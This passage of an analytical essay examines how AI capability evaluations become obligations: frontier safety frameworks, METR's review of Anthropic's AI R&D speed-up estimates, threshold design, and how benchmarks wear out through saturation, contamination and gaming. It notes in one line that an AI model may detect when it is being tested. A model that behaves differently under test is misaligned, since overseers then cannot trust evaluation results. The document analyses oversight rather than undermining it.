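| Measure (out of 100) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of applicants judged correctly | 92 | 84 |
| Equal treatment: the less-selected group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's | 60 | 90 |
| Robustness: share judged correctly in a new region | 80 | 76 |

An overall score is a weighted average:

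score = w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · equal treatment + w₃ · robustness

An employer who cares mostly about accuracy might give it a weight of 0.7, with 0.1 for equal treatment and 0.2 for robustness. System A then scores 86.4 and System B scores 83.0. With equal weights, A scores 77.3 and B scores 83.3. If robustness keeps its weight of 0.2, B overtakes A when the weight on equal treatment passes about 0.19. Only the weights change in these comparisons, and the employer can't determine which weights to use from the test results alone.

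With separate measures, the buyer can set a minimum for each. Requiring at least 80 for equal treatment rules out A, however accurate it is, and requiring at least 85 for accuracy rules out B. A buyer who wants both minimums met must find a third system or openly lower one of them. Separate measures also make some tricks harder. For example, a developer could achieve nearly equal selection rates by picking applicants at random, but accuracy would fall sharply.

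Gasser and colleagues accept that regulators want definite thresholds and that the public wants clear judgements, which helps explain why single scores are popular. Setting a minimum is as much a value judgement as choosing a weight, but a rejected applicant can see a minimum of 80 for equal treatment and argue that it should be 90. A weight of 0.19 inside an average is much harder to notice or dispute.

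### Speed, expertise and secrecy

Wide participation has drawbacks. The public-spaces project took two years, and a developer might replace its model several times in that period. Broad consultation can also make standards less clear. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* warns that one group may contest another's criteria, and that criteria from one culture may not suit others. Repeated consultations can also wear participants out and often rely on their unpaid work.

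Some dangers also need specialists to assess them, because a public meeting can't establish whether a recipe for a pathogen would work. Publishing the tasks from a bioweapons test could help somebody make a weapon, and it would let developers train their models on the answers. If every test had to be open to everyone, evaluators might have to give up the tests that matter most for preventing mass casualties.

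These are good reasons to leave some tests to experts, but they don't give experts a special claim to decide what is worth testing. The public can set priorities while specialists design and run the tests. Patients and hospital staff could ask Larkfield to test attacks on hospitals before attacks on banks, and say how long a shutdown they could tolerate. Security engineers could then build the simulated hospital and keep its weaknesses secret. Gasser and colleagues propose something similar for reviews of AI platforms, in which engineers, independent researchers and affected users would discuss who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure.

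Priorities also change more slowly than models, so consultation needn't start again with every release. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) observes that the findings of public workshops often end up in reports, which can't be run as tests on the next model. It proposes turning each concern into a saved test, as software engineers do with bugs to stop them from returning. For example, when a medical chatbot gave a British user an Australian emergency number, the complaint could have become an automatic check on every later version.

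This division of labour is weakest where specialists turn a concern into a test. Residents who ask for inclusive streets may get a test of how streets look. The people who raised a concern should therefore be able to check whether the test addresses it, and the specialists should have to answer their objections. Checking is simple when the test is about an emergency number. If the test is secret, a few representatives could see the tasks under a confidentiality agreement and report publicly on whether the test matched the concern. Everyone else would have to trust these representatives, so the public would need a say in choosing them.

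## How does a test result become an obligation?

Even a test that covers the right concern creates no obligations until someone decides which results trigger which duties. For the most advanced models, developers mostly decide this themselves, in safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A few laws now give these frameworks some legal force, but the companies still write them.

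### From a danger to a safeguard

A framework starts by identifying a danger and how it might come about. For example, specialists might conclude that novices who want a biological weapon can find instructions but usually fail at the laboratory work. The developer then sets a capability threshold, which is normally a description rather than a score. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such a weapon.

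Nobody can test that directly, so the developer chooses tests that should give a warning before a model reaches that point. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that starts with the tests that need the fewest resources. Testers first check whether the new model outscores an older one that the developer considers safe. If it does, they look for bottlenecks, which are skills an attack requires, and check whether the model supplies them. If no bottleneck seems to remain, they can simulate the threat with an uplift study, in which novices work through its main steps.

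A bottleneck test can show that a model is safe only if the experts are right that attackers can't work around the missing skill. A simulation doesn't depend on that assumption, but it takes longer and needs enough participants to detect a real difference.

Someone must then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. This takes judgement even when the scores are clear, because no test score defines "significant help". If the model has crossed it, the developer applies safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers, limits on who can use it, or stronger protection against theft.

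A developer can fail to apply safeguards even when every earlier step has worked. In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in an August 2026 risk report.

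### Who decides, and what follows

Some frameworks attach particular safeguards to each threshold. The Forum notes that others require a second assessment of how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. The three best-known frameworks also differ in how they describe the decision.

| Framework | Thresholds | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Stated capabilities, including AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | The company, where a "responsible scaling officer" oversees the policy | Periodic risk reports, plus safeguards such as weapons filters |
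| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" levels for each danger | Leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group and with oversight from a board committee | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels", with earlier alert thresholds | Internal governance bodies | A response plan and a reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable |

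Particular safeguards are easier for outsiders to check, because they can ask whether a filter is running, for example. A second assessment can consider how well a safeguard performs, but it requires another judgement by the same company. Each of the three developers ultimately judges its own case, so it is both the actor and the forum in Bovens's terms.

Developers can reduce the conflict of interest without removing it. The Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, and specifying who is responsible for the final decision. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board and may request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

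### Who has to prove what

Suppose the regulator of Larkfield, the invented developer, sets a threshold at a 20% success rate and accepts only conclusions that hold at 95% confidence. With 20 runs and the exact method, nine successes would show that the model is above the threshold, because the interval would start at 23%. Only zero successes would show that it is below, because even one leaves a true rate of 25% plausible. One to eight successes, including the seven Larkfield got, would prove neither.

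The burden of proof decides what happens when a test result proves neither danger nor safety. If the regulator has to prove danger, Larkfield can release the model without extra safeguards even after eight successes. If Larkfield has to prove safety, a single success obliges it to add them.

More runs would narrow the undecided range, but only for the harness Larkfield used. A regulator can prove that a model is dangerous with one harness that elicits the capability, while a developer trying to prove that it is safe has to account for every harness an attacker might plausibly build.

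Some campaigners against the development of superhuman AI think evaluation regimes put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Leading experts have warned of human extinction but disagree about how likely it is and how to prevent it, so these campaigners argue that developers should have to show that their research is safe before they continue. Evaluation regimes instead let the research continue until somebody finds a dangerous capability in a particular model. The evaluator is often a charity or a government institute whose access the developer can withdraw. A clean result also cannot show that a model is safe, and the AI Security Institute says that its tests are not meant to designate any system as safe.

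Defenders of evaluation reply that developers never bore this burden. In most countries a company may sell a new product until legislators restrict it, so the public already had to make the case for rules. Legislators who want to shift the burden will also need tests and people who know how to run them. US drug regulation developed in stages, and until 1962 Congress did not require manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked before selling them.

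This reply shows that testing is compatible with a stricter regime, but not that it will lead to one. Legislators might decide that a working system of voluntary tests is enough.

### When a company argues its own case

The frameworks formally put some of the burden on developers, who have to explain why a model is below a threshold or why their safeguards are enough. The effect depends on the quality of the explanation, and critics say companies' reports often fail to support their conclusions. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat the company's expert baseline on three of four biological tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI placed it just below the threshold for high risk without saying which results would have put it above. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts.

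METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined one such argument. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, broad questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

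METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. This partly defends Anthropic, since a poorly argued conclusion can still be true, but a reader with only the risk report had no good way of knowing whether this one was. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied substantially on evidence that was not public. The review still had some effect, because METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version to reflect the changes they had discussed.

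People acting in good faith can also write weak reports. Karnofsky, who proposed if-then commitments in 2024, later joined Anthropic and led a rewrite of its policy, which the company adopted in February 2026. In a post about the change, he explained that if crossing a hard threshold means a company must stop, and the required safeguards aren't ready, its staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the model is below the threshold or that weaker safeguards will do.

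The new policy relied less on promises to stop and more on regular public reports about risk. A finding of danger therefore obliges the company to do less, which weakens its incentive to deny that a model is dangerous. But promises to stop can be useful when a threshold is still some way off, because they give a company that expects to cross it a reason to start building safeguards early.

### Anthropic's factor of two

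One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI development. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating the work, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

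In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version of the report. Its central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

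Conventional tests did little to settle the question. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that its models scored close to the maximum. A saturated test can't show that a model lacks the next level of ability.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025. The figures below appear in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its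 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| METR's estimate | Current pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |

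The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about task difficulty. According to Brinsa, most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9 once METR included recent internal models, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Someone with access only to public models could have reached a lower figure through sound analysis.

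METR also had to judge what caused the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, that share implies a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72, from AI alone. At the same share, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast for AI alone to double the pace. Anthropic's rule doesn't clearly require AI alone to do so, because a doubling that is mostly due to AI could count as "plausibly attributable" to it. The estimates are close enough to 2 that the choice of reading could determine whether the rule's condition is met.

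The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed during 2024, when it introduced models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Nobody credits AI assistants for OpenAI's speedup, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's isn't the result of the same training improvement, made a year later.

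This fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for models from all developers and its view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It would also affect the baseline. If Anthropic's earlier pace was unusually slow and a fair baseline would be 20% higher, 1.9 becomes about 1.6. But the index can't show why progress has stayed fast since then, and METR had seen other evidence about that.

Some of the softer evidence looks far more dramatic. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and was writing personally, argues that the figure is compatible with a mere doubling of progress. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside training compute, so their development might have to speed up 2 to 3 times to double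 the whole. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and computing matter equally, then

speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour)

and labour would have to speed up by 2² to 3², or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The agreement between 10 and 12 is weak support, since both numbers are rough and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

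### What the public could not see

Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. But Anthropic removed nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report for METR, although it had the right to redact or veto that review.

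Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, because a report meant to warn about rapid progress would do harm if rivals learned from it how to go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

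That reason supports keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from every forum. A regulator or a legislative committee could examine it in private, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena it. Without such a body, outsiders could learn METR's conclusion but could not test it against the evidence METR considered most important.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

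Anthropic's position changed within days. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an investor document filed on 2 November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in a further amendment that it had now met it. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall pace of its research, not on the performance of current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from the day before that amendment, had said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the amendment is about the company's future progress.

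Because the policy said "expect", Anthropic could act without settling whether the right figure was 1.9 or 2, which was more cautious than waiting for proof. METR's findings gave the forecast some support. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. But outsiders can't easily challenge a forecast that depends on unreleased models and internal plans. A company that wanted to delay could also have relied on the word, saying in good faith that it didn't yet expect a doubling.

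### An uncertain estimate and a sharp line

Anthropic's public wording in August was defensible if the threshold applied only to the central estimate, which had not reached 2. It was still a poor guide to the company's position, because nothing important changes between 1.97 and 2. A threshold turns a small difference in an estimate into a large difference in what a company must do. If the company decides how to handle uncertainty after seeing the estimate, it can often choose whether the threshold has been met. METR's main result leads to different conclusions under four rules that Anthropic could have adopted in advance.

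| Rule | Does an estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, trigger it? |
|---|---|
| Act when the best estimate reaches 2 | No |
| Act when the whole interval is above 2 | No |
| Act unless the whole interval is below 2 | Yes |
| Act when the best estimate reaches a warning level of 1.5 | Yes |

The rules that require action put the burden on the developer, either directly or through a safety margin. A rule also has to specify the analysis, because METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models would fall below even the warning level. It should state the baseline period, the measure, the models covered, including unreleased ones, and who resolves disputes.

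A margin has to allow for time as well as error. The August report covered the period up to 15 July but came out a month later, and METR's assessment followed in November. If g is how much the measure rises each month, a simple rule is

warning level = threshold − g × (months between assessments + months needed to prepare safeguards)

Suppose the speed-up factor rises by 0.05 a month, the developer assesses it every six months, and new safeguards take four months. The warning level is then 2 − 0.05 × (6 + 4), or 1.5. If progress is accelerating, the monthly rise will grow and the margin must be wider.

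A warning level is also a sharp cutoff, and a company could argue about 1.45 just as it argued about 1.97. But a mistake there does less damage because the company still has time to correct it. A warning level also produces more false alarms. A developer that prepares expensive safeguards too early may fall behind rivals with no such rule, which gives it a reason to set a small margin or to abandon the margin under pressure.

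How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on the costs. If safeguards cost C and would prevent harm worth H when the model really is dangerous, acting makes sense when the probability of danger, p, satisfies

p > C / H

If safeguards cost $50 million and could prevent $1 billion of harm, the developer should act once the probability of that harm passes 5%. Waiting for 95% confidence would be strange. But the developer pays for the safeguards while other people suffer most of the harm, so a company that counts only its own losses will set the required probability too high. The people who would be harmed therefore have a strong claim to help set it, and they need to do so before anyone knows the test result.

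## Do capability measures stay valid as systems improve?

A threshold set in advance is of little use if its test stops being informative before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August 2026. Laws take years to pass and often stay in force for decades. Anyone who ties a legal duty to a test therefore needs to know how tests fail and whether a regulator can replace one without rewriting the law.

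### Three ways a test wears out

When the leading systems all score near the top of a test, the test is saturated and hides further progress. In the educational-testing model with a = 1, a system whose ability rises from equal to a question's difficulty to 2 units above it goes from a 50% success rate to 88%. An equal improvement from 3 units above to 5 raises the rate only from 95% to 99%, a difference that a few badly written questions could hide.

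A saturated test still works for some rules. If a duty applies to any model that can break into a particular network, the test works even when every model succeeds. It fails when the rule also has a stricter level for more capable models, or when a developer wants to show that its model can't do anything harder.

Contamination happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Gasser and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally ended up in the training set. Suppose a share c of the questions has leaked, the model has memorised all of those, and its success rate on the rest is p. Then

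observed score = c + (1 − c) · p

If a quarter of the questions have leaked and p is 60%, the model scores 70%.

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart described another kind of decay, in which people who know how they will be assessed start working towards the measure instead of the goal behind it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. An AI model may also detect a test, even if no one programmed it to.

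Training towards a test can also produce real skill. A developer that trains its model on thousands of programming problems usually gets a model that programs better, and the score misleads only where the test differs from the work people care about. But some abilities are much easier to train than others, partly because tasks with answers that software can check are convenient both for testing and for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that it might not extend to other work. Automatic tests may therefore cover the tasks on which models improve fastest.

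### How a time horizon works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, expressed scores in human working time to give them a meaning outside the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

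P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is again the educational-testing model, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty.

Take a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, which are close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Human time for the task | log h − log t | Predicted success rate |
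|---|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 2.30 | 80% |
| 3 hours | 1.39 | 70% |
| 12 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 48 hours | −1.39 | 30% |

The same model has a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability and about 1.2 hours at 80%. If a rule did not specify the reliability level, the model's horizon under that rule could differ by a factor of ten depending on which level a court chose.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several other misreadings. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI agent can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and experienced staff would often be quicker. The 50% success rate applies across tasks, not to each task separately. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third,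 and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help an attacker only on that last group.

### Twelve hours, or anywhere from 5 to 66

In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top.

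The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 19 were estimated to take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. None took more than 30 hours. With so little data on long tasks, the result depended heavily on the shape of the curve.

METR (2026) showed that a model's estimated time horizon can fall when its performance improves. When METR changed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had made the fitted curve shallower, so predicted success dropped to 50% only at longer task lengths. Removing them made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon. Under a rule with a threshold of 10 hours for the 50% horizon, a developer could have escaped its duties by making its model more reliable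 at easy tasks.

METR also tried giving every model the same slope. This version predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the alternatives did, and implied a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

Leaving out the tasks that are public online, about 15% of the suite, cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, which could be a sign of contamination. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 scored 86% to 100% and its predecessor at most 50%. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on these tasks, simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and the model also did well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR suspected that the drop reflected how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. A gap between results on public and private tasks is a reason to investigate contamination, but doesn't prove it.

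In May 2026, METR added a warning that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It did not release its next task suite until late November. A law that relied on the time horizon would have had no dependable measure of the leading models for six months.

### Longer tasks, rougher times

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented new METR results on 20 November showing that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Twenty-seven hours is well inside the old interval for Opus 4.6, so the earlier suite could not have ruled out a horizon that long in February. People still report the level loosely. For example, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes recent models as finishing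 tasks of about a working week, although 27 hours is less than three and a half eight-hour days.

METR has reduced saturation in the new suite partly by accepting less certain task lengths. Most of the suite's human completion times are estimates, according to Faisal. METR's March analysis found that 80% of single timed attempts fell within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. Averaging four successful attempts would reduce the factor for timed attempts to about 1.6, but even having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work.

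METR also added tasks whose answers software can't check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that staff found none of the evaluations useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The researchers' grades show improvement but can't yield a doubling time, because nobody knows how far apart the grades are. There are also few such tasks, so a regulator would struggle to base a threshold on them.

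A horizon on METR's scale is also a poor guide to how much ordinary research a model can take over inside a company. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts on that scale with data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes (after an adjustment) and 9 minutes, so the extrapolations were roughly 9 and 6 hours. The exact ratios deserve little weight because Naam worked from other benchmark scores instead of METR's direct measurements, and because employees' tasks often depend on company knowledge that isn't in the prompt. But OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite.

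### A firm trend and loose levels

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. METR treats each time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. Accounting for those failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

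Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. If every human time is wrong by the same factor c, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, and it cancels when one horizon is divided by another:

(c · h₂) / (c · h₁) = h₂ / h₁

The doubling time depends only on this ratio and on the time between the two releases. An error that grows with task length wouldn't cancel out of the ratio. If METR gave the harder tasks to faster workers, for example, the long tasks would look too short and recent growth would look too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

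If the factor of 2.3 applied to the November results, a model with a measured horizon of 27 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. A regulator couldn't say with confidence whether such a model was above a 40-hour threshold. It could plan much better for when models would cross that threshold, because horizons currently grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months, and an error that large in the measured horizon would shift the expected crossing date by only that much.

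Projecting METR's doubling time forward assumes that the trend continues. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four statistical models that matched METR's data equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. The doubling time is therefore robust only for AI models that already exist.

### Which rules need a quantity

Even a perfectly measured horizon might not show how much better one model is than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning one on which every step represents the same increase. Temperature has such a scale, because going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C. A mathematics exam lacks one, so although someone who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, it would be a mistake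 to call them 50% better.

Time horizons show the problem. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. That step was bigger than all earlier progress if measured in hours, but the same as going from 5 minutes to 12 if measured in doublings. The data can't show which measure is right. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that doublings aren't equal steps either. They reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how the difficulty of tasks rose with the time they take humans. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

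Lewis makes a similar objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR used to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. The size of a step on the index depends on an assumed curve that converts benchmark scores into a measure of capability. People also design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so an apparent acceleration may partly reflect changes in the benchmarks.

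The choice of scale matters for Anthropic's threshold, which depends on whether progress is twice as fast. Suppose an index rises from 10 to 20 in ten months and then from 20 to 30 in five. Progress on that index is now twice as fast. If true capability were the square of the index, progress would be 3.3 times as fast, and if it were the logarithm, 1.2 times, even though all three scales rank the models in the same order.

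A company could define "twice as fast" as twice the rate of progress on a named index. Outsiders could then check the calculation, and law often relies on conventional numbers. But the company would still need a separate argument that this doubling marked a real danger. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed another measure of the pace of development, perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Perplexity has no nearby ceiling, but Lewis thinks prediction accuracy does not provide a reliable interval scale for capability either.

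Lewis accepts that the order of models roughly survives these problems, and many rules need little more.

| Rule | What the measure has to provide |
|---|---|
| Run extra tests on any model that outscores all earlier ones | An ordering |
| Treat a model as safe if it is weaker than one already judged safe | An ordering, with equal effort in both tests |
| Add safeguards when a model breaks into a given network in 20% of runs | A success rate on a fixed test |
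| Add safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours | An ordering, and accurate human times |
| Act when progress becomes twice as fast | Steps of equal size |
| Charge developers in proportion to capability | Steps of equal size and a true zero |

To apply most capability thresholds, evaluators need to know only whether a model is above or below the threshold, not by how much. The difficulty is keeping the threshold at the same level of capability when the test changes.

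### Testing the tests

Gasser and colleagues argue that such changes will never stop. They see the decay as structural because the tests belong to the same competitive system as the models they measure. Companies want good results, so they learn what evaluators look for, and each new benchmark becomes the next target. Gasser and colleagues call this the measurement trap.

A model's weights normally stay fixed during an evaluation, so the claim that models absorb the lessons of a test while taking it is overstated. Adaptation comes later, when the developer trains the next version. How much validity a measure loses also depends on the test. A multiple-choice test about hacking can reward tricks that are useless for hacking. But if a model trained to attack networks then breaks into one it has never seen, its training is no reason to discount the result. Tests that closely resemble the dangerous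 task should be harder to game, though they still saturate.

The proposed remedies don't depend on decay being inevitable. Independent reviewers would regularly check whether each measure still tracked what it was supposed to, and regulators would use several evaluators with different incentives. Every major benchmark would expire on a set date unless someone had shown again that it worked. Reviewers would watch for sudden saturation, shrinking differences between leading systems, leaked questions, and scores that rise without matching improvements in real use.

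That last check needs information about real use, which is scarce. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that methods for monitoring AI after release are much less developed than methods for testing it before release.

They also want institutions to learn from failed measures instead of only replacing them. They borrow the management theorist Chris Argyris's term "double loop learning", which means questioning the assumptions that made a measure seem adequate. For example, METR's new suite added longer programming tasks, which repaired the old measure, but it also added judgement tasks, which tested the assumption that checkable work could stand in for research as a whole.

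### Changing the test without moving the line

Developers need to know their duties before they spend years and billions of dollars on a model, and expiry dates seem to make that harder. Rapid growth in time horizons makes it harder still. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. A suite meant to last a year from a 27-hour horizon would need tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Cotra doubts that time horizons are still a meaningful measure for tasks that long, because people can usually split a month-long software project into shorter pieces and share them out. METR already excludes tasks that divide too easily, because it doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task.

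A legislature can define the danger and the duty in the statute, such as requiring extra safeguards for models that can break into defended networks, and leave the current test to a schedule that the regulator revises. Gasser and colleagues point to a precedent in US rules for AI medical devices, under which a company specifies in advance what it will change after release and how it will validate each change. A regulator could similarly commit in advance to fixed review dates, a notice period and a published method for replacing a test.

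The method could use reference models. Suppose Larkfield's regulator replaces the simulated network with a harder one and runs three older models on both networks, with these invented results.

| Reference model | Success on the old network | Success on the new network |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 4% |
| B | 20% | 9% |
| C | 40% | 22% |

The old threshold was 20%, model B's success rate on the old network. Model B succeeds in 9% of runs on the new network, so the equivalent threshold is 9%. Larkfield's model succeeded in 35% of runs on the old network and now succeeds in 18%. If the regulator had kept the threshold at 20%, Larkfield would have escaped its duties without changing anything. This conversion needs only an ordering, but many runs. Measuring model B's 9% to within 3 percentage points would take about 350 runs, or $17,500 at $50 a run.

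In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, which is reassuring, though those intervals were wide. METR had estimates for 33 models under the old suite but didn't rerun the rest, in some cases because they were no longer publicly available. A regulator that wants continuity should therefore require developers to keep old models available for testing.

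Scores on one test can't be converted to scores on the other if the two tests rank the reference models differently. The regulator then has to decide which test better measures the danger, and some developers will gain or lose from the decision. No procedure can make that decision predictable, because the regulator has only just learned that one of its tests was measuring something other than the danger. The regulator can limit the disruption by explaining its decision and by judging each model under the test in force when its assessment began, except when a danger is urgent.

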